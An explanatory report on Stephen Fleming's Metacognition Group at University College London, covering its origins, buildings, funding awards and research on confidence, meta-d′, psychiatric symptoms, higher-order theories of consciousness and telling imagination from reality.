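# Stephen Fleming's Metacognition Group at University College London: its history, people and funding

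## What is the Metacognition Group, and how did it begin?

The Metacognition Group, or MetaLab, is a cognitive neuroscience laboratory at University College London (UCL). Stephen Fleming, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, leads it. Its members study how people judge their own perceptions, memories and decisions, how the brain supports those judgements, and how the judgements relate to conscious experience. Most of the work combines behavioural experiments with brain scanning and computational models. Fleming also works with clinicians on conditions that distort self-awareness, such as dementia and psychosis.

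Metacognition is the ability to monitor, judge and control one's own thinking. Suppose a player in a pub quiz rates how sure she is of each answer from 1 to 4. That number is her confidence, or her estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. If most of her 4s turn out right and most of her 1s wrong, she has high metacognitive sensitivity, meaning her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Metacognitive bias is the tendency to be more or less confident overall, regardless of how many answers are right. A teammate who gets just as many right but writes 4 beside nearly every answer has a high bias, and his ratings won't help the team decide which answers to discuss.

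Psychologists had reasons to distrust this kind of self-report. When experimenters secretly swapped the face or supermarket product a person had just chosen, many people failed to notice and explained why they had picked the one they had turned down. The philosopher Auguste Comte had a deeper objection. He thought it paradoxical that a mind might split in two to watch itself. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, reply that the brain is a network in which some regions, such as the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, may process what lower regions pass up to them. They credit the psychologist John Flavell with a systematic approach, in which he collected people's reports about their own memory and studied the reports themselves, since an experimenter can check them against how well people actually remember.

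### From confidence ratings to meta-d′

In a typical experiment, participants make a choice and then rate their confidence in it. *Going ‘meta’*, a 2025 review of metacognition in functional neurological disorder, describes a task in which a participant sees two squares, decides which holds more dots, and rates her confidence in that decision. The experimenter can make the task harder by reducing the difference in the number of dots. Ratings like these go back to the 1880s, when Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had observers use a scale from 0, for no preference between the answers, to 3, for strong confidence. Some later researchers asked for bets instead, because they thought people had little reason to reveal their true confidence unless they could gain or lose by it.

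Suppose a participant gets 80 of 100 trials right. She reports high confidence on 60 of those 80 and on 5 of her 20 errors. She is therefore highly confident on 75 per cent of her correct trials and 25 per cent of her errors, and the gap between these percentages roughly indicates her metacognitive sensitivity.

That gap is hard to turn into a trustworthy number. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) compares several methods. A plain correlation between confidence and accuracy mixes up sensitivity and bias, so someone too shy ever to report high confidence gets a poor score, however well she knows her own mistakes. A better method splits the rating scale into "low" and "high" confidence at every possible point. For each split, it plots the percentage of correct answers rated high against the percentage of wrong answers rated high, then measures the area under the resulting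 curve. An area of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about accuracy. In theory, bias doesn't affect this area, but task difficulty does, so the same person will look more self-aware on an easy task than on a hard one.

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau developed a measure called meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime") to deal with this. It builds on d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells a signal from noise. If the task is to report whether a faint pattern is present, then

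d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real patterns that a participant reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of blank trials on which she reports a pattern. The function z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. A participant with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent has a d′ of about 2.0. A participant who only guesses has a d′ of zero.

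Someone who guesses blindly cannot know which guesses were lucky, so the quality of a person's decisions limits how well their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, the mathematics behind d′, lets a researcher calculate that limit, which is how well an ideal judge with the same d′ would separate them. To get meta-d′, the researcher runs the calculation backwards, taking the participant's actual confidence ratings and finding the d′ at which an ideal judge would have done equally well.

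Suppose this comes out at 1.5 for the participant whose d′ is 2.0. Then

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′ = 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75

On Fleming and Lau's interpretation, she has lost a quarter of the sensory evidence behind her decision by the time she rates her confidence. She is right on 84 per cent of trials, but her ratings are only about as informative as those of an ideal judge who is right on 77 per cent. Another participant with a d′ of 1.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.0 would do worse on the task and have lower metacognitive sensitivity, but her efficiency would be 1 because she uses all the evidence she had for her decision when she rates her confidence.

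The ratio can take extreme values when d′, its denominator, is close to zero, so some researchers take the logarithm of the ratio or subtract d′ from meta-d′ instead. A low ratio can also have different causes. The participant may have noisier evidence when she rates her confidence, or she may keep shifting her standard for what counts as "confident".

Even so, trial-by-trial ratings are far more informative than a single self-assessment. If someone rates her own memory four out of ten and then does well on a test, she might be modest or have no insight into her memory, and a single rating can't distinguish the two. Fleming and Lau apply this point to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the worst performers misjudge themselves the most. They argue that some of this is to be expected, because people with a low d′ have less to base their confidence on. One-off ratings can't show whether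 unskilled people also have lower metacognitive efficiency.

### Fleming's training and the 2010 brain study

Fleming earned a degree in psychology with physiology at Oxford in 2006 and a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at UCL in 2011, according to the CV in the Max Planck UCL Centre's *Stephen Fleming*. Ray Dolan and Chris Frith, both of UCL's imaging centre at Queen Square, supervised his doctorate. Their names come from Academic Tree's *Steve Fleming*, an entry in an online genealogy of researchers that users can edit.

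In 2010, while still a doctoral student, Fleming published *Relating introspective accuracy to individual differences in brain structure* in *Science* with Rimona Weil, Zoltan Nagy, Dolan and Geraint Rees. "Introspective accuracy" here means metacognitive sensitivity. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation where he is a fellow, highlights the paper as one of five in its biography of him, *Steve Fleming*.

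Thirty-two healthy volunteers took part. On each trial they saw two brief displays of striped patches, chose the one in which a single patch had higher contrast than the rest, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A staircase procedure kept everyone at roughly 71 per cent correct by making the odd patch fainter after correct answers and clearer after errors. The experimenters measured each person's metacognitive sensitivity as the area under the curve. Although the volunteers performed about equally well on the task, they differed a good deal in how well their confidence tracked their errors. Those with higher sensitivity tended to have more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Sensitivity also correlated with the fine structure of white matter connected to that region.

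The staircase is important to the argument because metacognitive sensitivity normally rises with performance. Without a control like this, a brain region that helps people see could be mistaken for one that helps them judge how well they see. But thirty-two people is a small sample for correlating behaviour with brain anatomy, and a correlation can't show that extra tissue makes anyone a better judge of themselves.

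Later studies have supported parts of the finding:

- Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, asked whether the behavioural measure picks up something stable about a person. Participants judged contrast in one task and orientation in another. Their metacognitive ability correlated strongly across the two, while their performance did not. Fleming, Weil and Rees were among the researchers, so this was a follow-up from much the same team, and it tested the trait and not its link to anatomy.
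- McCurdy and colleagues came closer to a replication in 2013, in a study that Fleming and Lau cite. They also found a link between frontal volume and metacognitive efficiency for vision. For memory, the link was with a different region, the precuneus.
- In 2014 Fleming and three colleagues reported that patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex had impaired metacognition for perception but not for memory. This is better evidence that the region does some of the work, since it doesn't rest on normal variation in brain size.

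In *Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Judgments of Learning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2017) related the accuracy of these judgements to the volume and connections of the left mid-insula, a region folded inside the brain. A judgement of learning is a prediction, made while studying, of whether one will remember an item later. The 2010 result concerned confidence in a visual decision already made, so the 2017 finding neither confirms nor contradicts it. The finding is consistent with Fleming and Dolan's view that judgements before and after a task may depend on partly different brain regions.

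### When the group started

After his doctorate, Fleming did postdoctoral work with Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist then at New York University. Academic Tree lists Fleming at Oxford from 2011 to 2015 and does not include New York among his affiliations, but Fleming and Dolan give his address in their 2012 review as the Center for Neural Science at New York University.

The 2014 paper with Lau clears up most of this. Its four addresses are Oxford, New York University, Columbia and the University of California, Los Angeles, and the last two belong to Lau. Fleming therefore seems to have held positions at Oxford and New York University at the same time for at least part of the period, and Academic Tree lists only one of them. The printed addresses are better evidence because authors supply them at the time. How he divided those four years between the two cities is less certain.

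The best estimate for the start of the group is 2015. Academic Tree dates Fleming's return to UCL to that year and lists a research assistant under him for 2015–16. The July 2014 paper has no UCL address, which is consistent with that date. The group would then be about three years older than his Sir Henry Dale Fellowship, which began in 2018. The exact year is uncertain, though, because the main source is a user-edited site and a laboratory with one assistant has no clear starting date.

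### Three homes in Bloomsbury

The group has always been spread over more than one building. Its lab handbook listed members at three sites a few minutes' walk apart: the Department of Experimental Psychology at 26 Bedford Way, the imaging centre at 12 Queen Square, and the Max Planck UCL Centre in Russell Square House (MetaLab, 2021).

Fleming is a professor in the Department of Experimental Psychology and leads the group at the imaging centre, according to *Steve Fleming*, a Gresham College speaker biography. The group also had desks and a seminar programme at Bedford Way.

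The group uses scanners at the Functional Imaging Laboratory in Queen Square, known there as the FIL. The laboratory opened in 1994 with money from Wellcome, a large British charitable foundation for health research. It has two 3-tesla MRI scanners for research and a stronger 7-tesla machine, which a crane lifted over Queen Square in May 2019. It also has equipment for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. MRI locates brain activity more precisely, while MEG is much better at timing it. In 2021 the group's members were also expected to attend the centre's Friday meetings, where researchers presented scanning projects before carrying them out.

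The group's home has changed its name several times. It became the Wellcome Trust Centre for Neuroimaging in 2006 and later the Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging. By 2024 the group's papers listed the "Department of Imaging Neuroscience" instead, which was more than a new name for the same unit. The Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging described itself as the staff of the FIL and the Max Planck UCL Centre, who together formed the UCL department, so the two names overlapped for a while before the Wellcome name disappeared from the addresses on the papers.

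The UCL centre probably changed its name because Wellcome stopped funding centres. Wellcome's core funding had covered shared staff and equipment, and the UCL centre's last listed core grant was due to end in November 2021, according to 360Giving's *Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging*. In January 2024 Times Higher Education reported that Wellcome was winding down this support for all 15 of its centres, and that many core grants had run out at the end of 2023. Wellcome moved to a different kind of award, and in May 2023 it announced eight "Discovery Research Platforms", including one at UCL under Martina Callaghan for studying the brain as people engage with the real world, according to Wellcome's *From cells to societies*. This explanation for the name change is inferred from the timing, which fits well.

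The scanning laboratory continued to operate. In December 2025, UCL's job advertisement *Research Fellow in Methods Development for Brain-Body Imaging* (2025) described the Department of Imaging Neuroscience as the "home" of the FIL. Biographies that still place Fleming at the Wellcome Centre, including those at CIFAR and Gresham College, use the older name.

The group's third home is the Max Planck UCL Centre for Computational Psychiatry and Ageing Research, which UCL and Germany's Max Planck Society launched in April 2014 with sites in London and Berlin. Dolan, Fleming's former supervisor, directs it with Ulman Lindenberger of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Its researchers use computational models to study what causes psychiatric disorders and why people age differently, according to the centre's *About the Centre* page. Fleming's team appears there as the Metacognition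 and Computational Psychiatry Group. The centre has given the team a room for its weekly lab meeting, a link to a graduate school, and colleagues in Berlin. These include Douglas Garrett's group, which has worked with Fleming's on how uncertainty in behaviour relates to uncertainty in the brain.

The centre is still running, although its second term of funding has ended. That term followed an initial five years and covered 2019–2024, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Max Planck UCL Centre for Computational Psychiatry and Ageing Research*. UCL advertised a research post with two years of the centre's funding from April 2025, and in 2026 it described the Department of Imaging Neuroscience as the centre's host in its *Research Fellow in Cognitive Neuroimaging of Perception*. The graduate school has approval until September 2028. *Why do we need imagination–reality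 monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, August 2026) gave all three UCL addresses: Imaging Neuroscience, Experimental Psychology and the Max Planck centre. The terms on which the two partners continued the centre after 2024 are less clear.

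## Who has paid for the group's work?

The largest traceable awards to Fleming come from Wellcome, in partnership with the Royal Society, and from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a charity set up by the investor John Templeton. The awards differ in what they pay for. A salary fellowship pays one scientist and often covers some research costs, while a project grant pays for a defined piece of work. Core funding goes to a whole research centre rather than to any one group.

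| Award | Kind | Amount | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sir Henry Wellcome Postdoctoral Fellowship | Salary fellowship | Unconfirmed | From 2011, about four years | Mathematical models of self-awareness |
| Wellcome grant to the imaging centre | Core funding, not the group's own | £10,936,087 | December 2016 to November 2021 | Brain imaging to guide prognosis and treatment |
| Sir Henry Dale Fellowship | Salary fellowship | £844,232 | June 2018 to July 2024 | How the brain forms beliefs about ability |
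| Philip Leverhulme Prize | Prize | £100,000 | 2018 round, to spend over two or three years | Any scholarly purpose |
| European Research Council award | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| CIFAR fellowship | Network membership | Unconfirmed | Start unconfirmed, current in November 2026 | Brain, Mind & Consciousness programme |
| HOTTEST | Project grant | $3,207,052 | December 2023 to November 2026 | Tests of rival theories of consciousness |

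The end dates of the grants are planned ones, and a project can finish earlier or later.

### Wellcome's money

Fleming won a Sir Henry Wellcome Postdoctoral Fellowship in 2011, according to University College Oxford's *Spearman Medal* (2019). The fellowship supported four years of work on mathematical models of self-awareness in Daw's group in New York. That a British fellowship paid for work in New York would help explain why his 2014 paper with Lau listed addresses in both Oxford and New York. Four years from 2011 is 2015, the most likely year for the group's start.

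His next fellowship did not begin until June 2018. Who paid for the group's first three years is unclear.

For part of that time the group could draw on the imaging centre's shared scanners and staff, which Wellcome supported with a core grant of £10,936,087. The grant overlapped with the group's early years and paid for facilities its members used, but it belonged to the centre, and its lead applicant was Cathy Price, not Fleming. 360Giving, which publishes funders' grant data, describes a centre-wide purpose, to develop brain-scan measures that would help doctors predict the course of a patient's illness and plan treatment. *Consensus design of a calibration experiment for human fear conditioning*, a paper by researchers with no link to Fleming's group, also acknowledges the grant, under the same number, as the centre's core funding. The grant was about 13 times the size of Fleming's own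 Wellcome award, so adding it to the group's income would greatly overstate the total.

That award was the Sir Henry Dale Fellowship, which Wellcome runs with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Fleming won it on 31 May 2017, a year before it was due to start, with Price as his sponsor. The £844,232 averages about £137,000 a year over the planned six years and two months.

The fellowship funded research on self-belief, a lasting belief about one's own ability. A quiz player who thinks she is hopeless at history has a low self-belief, even if she is confident about one answer on the Tudors. In his project summary in 360Giving's *Improving self-awareness*, Fleming gives the example of someone with depression who thinks they can't succeed at anything new and so may never try. Such a belief could be hard to correct, because someone who never tries gets no evidence against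 it.

Fleming proposed to study how people form beliefs about themselves, what can change those beliefs, and how people use them to control what they do next. He expected a network in the middle and outer parts of the prefrontal cortex to be involved. He planned to record volunteers' brain activity with functional MRI and MEG while they made decisions, in tasks designed to separate the effects of past experience from those of difficulty. Large online studies would then relate these processes to mental health. The longer-term aim was to guide treatments, including neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. The fellowship mainly funded the basic science that such treatments would need, and its summary does not describe a clinical trial.

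Biographies that still call Fleming a Sir Henry Dale Fellow appear to be out of date, because the award was due to end in July 2024. They include his publisher John Murray Press's page, *Stephen M Fleming*, and his biography on Waking Up, a meditation app. The app's biography mentions his 2021 book, so it was probably accurate when written.

### The Leverhulme Prize

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in all subjects, gave Fleming a Philip Leverhulme Prize in 2018. The trust's programme for the prize dinner, *Philip Leverhulme Prizes Gala Dinner 2019* (2019), lists him among the 2018 winners. Rhodes (2018), in *Psychology strong in Leverhulme Prizes*, named him in November 2018 as one of the year's five winners in psychology. The Waking Up biography gives the year as 2017.

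The prize is for researchers within ten years of their doctorate. Each winner receives £100,000 to spend over two or three years on any scholarly purpose that advances their research. The trust's citation mentions Fleming's plans to explore links between metacognition and consciousness, but it is not clear how he spent the money.

CIFAR lists three other honours:

- the William James Prize from the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, in 2012
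- the British Academy's Wiley Prize in Psychology, in 2016
- the British Psychological Society's Spearman Medal, in 2019

None of these is known to have paid for the group's research.

### The European award and the CIFAR fellowship

The hardest award to trace is one from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers through Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. The award's title, number and amount are unconfirmed.

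Fleming may have won an ERC Consolidator Grant, which supports mid-career researchers, but this is unconfirmed. Five UCL academics won the grants in one round, according to India Education Diary's *UCL*, and the 313 winners across Europe shared €632 million, an average of about €2 million each. If Fleming was one of the five, that average is only a rough guide to what he received.

It is also unclear who paid. While Britain's membership of Horizon Europe was unsettled, the British government guaranteed the money for successful ERC bids, so a researcher could win an ERC competition but receive the money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency.

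A paper's acknowledgements usually show whether UKRI or the ERC paid for a grant. In *Structural network topology and cognitive control in very preterm born young adults*, for example, Dieter Wolke cites a UKRI grant number and says the money came under the government's guarantee for ERC Advanced Grants. A researcher whom the ERC pays directly cites the European programme and an ERC number instead, as one member of the fear-conditioning team did. A similar acknowledgement in one of Fleming's own papers would show which of them paid him.

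The CIFAR fellowship is better documented, except for its start date. Fleming, whose post is at UCL, is a fellow in CIFAR's Brain, Mind & Consciousness programme, a network of researchers from different institutions. The fellowship can come with research money. Two other researchers acknowledged partial support from a fellowship in the same programme in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025). Whether Fleming has received similar support, and how much, is unconfirmed.

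The programme also holds winter schools on the science of consciousness. The Templeton World Charity Foundation is giving CIFAR $1,091,815 between August 2022 and July 2027, mainly for five of these schools, according to its *Neuroscience of Consciousness Winter School in CIFAR’s Brain Mind & Consciousness Program*. That money goes to CIFAR, not to Fleming's group.

Fleming was certainly a member by November 2026, when *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain* (Barnett and Fleming, 2026) listed the programme as an affiliation. His CIFAR biography still uses the imaging centre's old name, which suggests that he joined some years earlier, but this is weak evidence because people often reuse old biographies.

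### HOTTEST

HOTTEST stands for "empirical tests of higher-order theories of consciousness". Fleming directs the project, and Axel Cleeremans of the Université Libre de Bruxelles is co-director. Its funding of $3,207,052 was worth about £2.5 million when the project began in December 2023, roughly three times the value of the Sir Henry Dale Fellowship. The two universities presumably share the money, but the split is unconfirmed.

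According to first-order theories, consciousness depends on the properties or strength of a perceptual representation. In global workspace theory, for example, a person consciously sees an apple when the brain broadcasts its representation of the apple widely enough for many other processes to use it. According to higher-order theories, strength or broadcasting is not enough, because consciousness depends on the brain monitoring or representing its own perceptual states.

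Neuroscientists have tested first-order theories much more directly than higher-order ones, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Empirical tests of higher-order theories of consciousness (HOTTEST)*. They also tend to treat higher-order theories as a single theory, although higher-order theorists disagree with one another about as much as first-order theorists do. HOTTEST is about two of those disagreements.

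**Are higher-order representations rich or sparse?** Suppose someone is looking at a green apple. On a sparse theory, the visual system represents the colour and shape, and the higher-order state adds only something like a label for how strong or reliable that signal is. The two together determine the experience. On a rich theory, the higher-order state determines the experience by itself, so it must contain the green, the shape and every other detail the person experiences. Both sides can agree that the apple looks vivid and detailed, but they disagree about where in the brain's processing the detail lies.

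Sparse theorists also disagree among themselves about what the label contains, including whether it distinguishes perception from imagination. Fleming has a stake in the result because his model, the higher-order state space (HOSS), seems closer to the sparse side. It treats a report of awareness as an inference about whether perception contains anything.

**Can higher-order representations misrepresent perception?** If the visual system strongly signals red while the higher-order state represents green, a non-relational theory implies that the person sees green, because experience follows the higher-order state even when it is wrong. Relational theorists rule this out. They think the first-order state supplies the content and the higher-order state only points to it or monitors it, so there is no second colour for the person to experience. A higher-order state can get the colour wrong in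 this way only if it has content of its own.

Fleming and Cleeremans set the project up as an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on experiments that could count against each theory. They also write down their predictions before collecting and analysing the data, as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* explains. This makes it harder for them to claim afterwards that their theory predicted an awkward result.

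The team planned separate experiments for the two questions, using three methods. Psychophysics measures how people's judgements change as the experimenter changes what they see. Neuroimaging can show which brain regions carry information about a colour or shape. Hypnotic suggestion may be useful because it could change what a person reports seeing while the picture stays the same. But a changed report need not mean a changed experience, since the person might just be going along with the suggestion. Agreement between the methods would therefore be more convincing than a result from hypnosis alone.

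The researchers also planned to collect large samples and hold out part of the data, then try to replicate any new finding on the held-out part using identical procedures. This is important for brain scans because each one contains so many measurements. If a researcher ran 1,000 independent tests where no real effects existed, with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about 50 would look significant by chance, but only two or three of those would be expected to pass the same test in the hold-out data. The team promised to make its procedures, data and analysis tools freely available.

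HOTTEST follows an earlier adversarial collaboration, by the Cogitate consortium, that has already produced evidence relevant to the rich theories. The consortium used brain recordings from 256 people to test global workspace theory against integrated information theory, which holds that the back of the brain is especially important for consciousness. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared. The burst did not appear, although the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture came on. The main prediction of integrated information theory, sustained synchronised activity at the back of the brain, also failed.

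*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, published in October 2026, connects the prefrontal result to higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies visual content. Those theories share the failed prediction, so the result is some evidence against them. It is weaker evidence against sparse theories, which don't require the prefrontal cortex to hold a detailed picture. But the experiment was not a test of rich against sparse theories. HOTTEST tests that difference more directly. Supporters of workspace theory have also published their own interpretation of the data.

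HOTTEST was due to end on 30 November 2026, and no results from its experiments have appeared yet. Large samples and a hold-out replication take time to analyse, so the lack of results isn't evidence of failure.

It is unclear what will replace this money. The group has no confirmed award that began after July 2024 and no confirmed funding specifically for AI research, though either could exist.

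## How did its research move from confidence to consciousness and AI?

The 2010 brain study and the meta-d′ measure dealt with how well confidence tracks accuracy, but did not explain how the brain forms confidence. Fleming and Nathaniel Daw proposed an explanation in 2017, and Fleming later reused its central idea in his model of consciousness.

### How people catch their own mistakes

People often know that they have pressed the wrong button as soon as they press it. The simplest models of confidence can't explain this, because they assume that a single internal sample of evidence determines both the choice and the confidence in it. Suppose someone has to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. If her sample leans left, she presses "left", and the further it leans, the more confident she is. Because she always picks the side that the sample favours, her confidence can never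 fall below 50 per cent, which amounts to guessing, so she could never judge that she had probably made a mistake.

In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) proposed that choices and confidence draw on two separate but related samples of evidence. Both samples come from the same dots, but each has some noise of its own, perhaps because the brain carries the evidence along parallel pathways. To judge her choice, the person combines her confidence sample with her "left" response and her beliefs about how reliable each is. She would do the same calculation to judge someone else's choice.

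Suppose the dots are really drifting right, but noise tips her decision sample to the left and she presses "left". Her confidence sample favours "right" by 20 to 1. She also knows that she gets 84 per cent of these trials right, so her own button press is evidence for "left", by 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1. If the noise in the two samples is independent, then

odds in favour of "right" = 20 / 5.25 ≈ 3.8 to 1

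confidence in her answer, "left" = 1 / (1 + 3.8) ≈ 0.21

Her confidence is below 0.5, so she realises that she has probably made a mistake. She has seen nothing new since she pressed the button. The evidence against her answer was already in her brain, but it hadn't determined her response. If the two samples were identical, she would have no way to catch the error.

Error detection alone doesn't prove the model right, because people could also notice a mistake from evidence that keeps arriving after a choice. A more distinctive prediction is that people's own actions inform their confidence, so their metacognitive sensitivity should be higher when they rate their confidence after choosing than before. While revising their paper, Fleming and Daw came across an existing anagram experiment whose results matched this prediction. They had also predicted that overall confidence would be lower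 after a choice, and it was in the anagram data, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They don't claim that every confidence judgement works like this.

The model also shows how someone can make choices as good as anyone's but be consistently overconfident or underconfident, because she misjudges how noisy her own evidence is. The group next looked for this kind of mismatch between confidence and performance in people with psychiatric symptoms.

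### Opposite shifts in confidence

Someone with depression might have low confidence only because they make worse decisions. *Psychiatric Symptom Dimensions Are Associated With Dissociable Shifts in Metacognition* (Rouault, Seow and colleagues, 2018) reports two online experiments designed to separate confidence from decision accuracy, with 498 and 497 participants after exclusions. In each of 210 trials, participants judged which of two boxes held more dots and rated their confidence. They then filled in questionnaires about their mental health.

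In the first experiment, people with more symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety or social anxiety were less confident but no less accurate. Obsessive-compulsive symptom scores were not linked to confidence.

The questionnaires overlap a great deal, though. In the second experiment the researchers therefore ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together, on all 209 questionnaire items. It produced three symptom dimensions, and two of them had opposite relationships with confidence:

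- People higher in anxiety and depression were less confident (β = −0.20).
- People higher in compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts were more confident (β = 0.23).

Here β is the change in confidence for each standard deviation of symptoms. Neither dimension was related to accuracy, which a staircase procedure held steady. The third dimension was social withdrawal.

The second shift had not shown up in the separate questionnaires. People who scored high on one of the two dimensions also tended to score high on the other, so the opposite effects probably masked each other.

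The result for metacognitive efficiency is much weaker. Efficiency seemed to be higher with anxiety and depression and lower with compulsivity, but neither effect survived correction for multiple comparisons. The participants were members of the general public, and the researchers didn't record their diagnoses. The study also can't show whether low confidence contributes to depression or results from it. The confidence shifts seem to be real, since *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* (2022) replicated both, although in that study the compulsive dimension also went with lower accuracy.

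### From confidence to awareness

Fleming's move into consciousness research came more from the 2017 model than from the psychiatric work. In *Metacognition* (2012), Fleming, Dolan and Frith had already reviewed how metacognition relates to consciousness. Blindsight is one reason to connect the two. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can tell stimuli apart well above chance while saying they see nothing, and they also have a poor sense of which answers they got right.

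In *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (2020), Fleming proposed that saying "I see something" is another inference about oneself, this time about one's own perception. In this model, HOSS, a lower level represents what is out there, such as red or green. A higher level represents only how likely it is that the lower level contains anything, not its colour or shape.

Suppose a screen shows a faint red patch, a faint green patch or nothing. The observer starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of a patch, and that red and green are equally likely. She then receives a noisy signal from her eyes. The table shows the calculation for two possible signals, one fairly strong and one weak.

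| | Red | Green | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before looking | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of getting the strong signal | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Belief after the strong signal | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of getting the weak signal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Belief after the weak signal | 19% | 6% | 75% |

She decides whether anything is there by adding the probabilities of red and green. After the strong signal the total is 70 per cent, so she reports seeing something. After the weak signal it is only 25 per cent, so she reports seeing nothing. But red is still three times as likely as green, so if an experimenter makes her guess a colour, she will usually guess correctly, which resembles blindsight.

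The model is also asymmetric, because something can be present in many ways but there is only one way for nothing to be present. If the observer becomes certain that she is seeing red, that belief rises from 25 to 100 per cent, a change of 2 bits. If she becomes certain that nothing is there, that belief rises from 50 to 100 per cent, a change of 1 bit. The gap would be wider with more possible colours. At the higher level, where the only options are "present" and "absent", the change is 1 bit either way.

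Fleming used this to explain "global ignition", the surge of activity across parietal and prefrontal cortex when people report seeing a briefly flashed word. Global workspace theorists interpret the surge as the brain broadcasting the word. In HOSS, the surge could come from the larger change in belief, if bigger changes need more neural activity. HOSS also implies that the higher level should respond about equally to presence and absence, and Fleming pointed to recordings from monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex that fit this. Because those recordings already existed, they support HOSS less strongly than a successful new prediction would. Members of the group later studied absence directly.

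HOSS is a model of what people report. Fleming deliberately left aside whether people can have conscious experiences that they are unable to report.

### Telling imagination from reality

Imagination is a problem for this account. If someone imagines a red patch, her visual system represents red although no patch is there. Something has to stop her from concluding that she sees one. Psychologists call the ability to tell imagination from perception "reality monitoring".

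In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. Her participants mistook the pictures for their own mental images. This suggests that the brain discounts whatever matches an image the person is trying to form.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested the idea with an updated version of Perky's experiment. Nadine Dijkstra studies mental imagery at UCL. Participants imagined tilted stripes while they watched flickering noise, and rated how vivid the stripes were. On the last trial the experimenters faded in real stripes without warning, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. They then asked whether the stripes had been real or imagined. Each of the 272 participants did this only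 once, because anyone who knows that real stripes might appear will start looking for them. (A figure caption in the paper gives 274 participants.)

People were more likely to call the stripes real when they matched what they were imagining (41 per cent) than when they didn't (25 per cent). If Perky was right, they should have been less likely to. Among those whose stripes matched, people who judged them real also reported more vivid imagery, averaging 3.12 against 2.16. They might have rated the real stripes by mistake, so Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment with 339 people and no real stripes. Those who wrongly thought they had seen some still reported more vivid imagery.

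The best explanation is that the brain adds imagined and perceived signals and treats the total as real if it passes a threshold. Dijkstra and Fleming also reanalysed brain scans from an earlier study. Activity in the anterior insula and two frontal regions rose both with the vividness of imagined pictures and with the visibility of real ones. But the activity patterns overlapped only slightly. A classifier trained to tell strong from weak experiences in one case was right only 52 or 53 per cent of the time in the other, where chance is 50.

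Confidence is little help with these mistakes. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (2024), Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming had 102 people, and then another 111, look for faint stripes over many trials. Imagining matching stripes made them more likely to report real ones. If they had recognised this bias as it happened, they would have been less sure of those reports, but their confidence shifted along with the bias. When asked about the whole task at the end, participants showed some insight into the effect, but this insight was unrelated to how well their confidence reflected the bias from trial to trial.

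In 2025 Dijkstra, Fleming and colleagues took the problem into the scanner, in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, published in *Neuron*. Participants looked for a faint pattern in noise while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. Newsio, an online news site, gives the number of volunteers as 26. The important region was the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain that helps process what people see. Stronger activity there made people more likely to judge a pattern real, whether or not it was. When they mistook imagined lines for real ones, the anterior insula was active too, according to Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?*

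Nakamura and Lau (2025) interpret the result in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* as showing that higher brain regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus. That would fit the two levels of HOSS well. But 26 people is a small sample, and activity that rises in two regions at once doesn't show that one monitors the other. To test this, researchers would need to disrupt one of the regions and see whether people's judgements change.

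In a 2026 paper with the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Dijkstra and colleagues ask why a brain would risk this confusion. To imagine whether a sofa will fit through a door, a person needs what her perceptual system has learned about how objects look when they turn. A separate system for imagination would avoid any confusion, but it would have to duplicate all of that knowledge. Reusing the perceptual system is more efficient, but the brain then needs some way to tell whether it is perceiving or imagining.

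They doubt that any single clue is enough to tell imagination from perception, so the brain probably has to weigh several. Imagined scenes usually have less detail than real ones, but not always. Deliberate effort is also a poor guide, because some images come to mind unbidden and people also use effort to attend to real things. In *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) discuss recordings from single neurons in people that support the idea of a shared system for seeing and imagining. Many neurons that respond to particular objects had similar preferences during both.

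### Could a machine have the same kind of self-monitoring?

Fleming's models describe computations that don't have to be carried out by neurons. If consciousness depends on computations like these, researchers can examine whether an AI system performs them.

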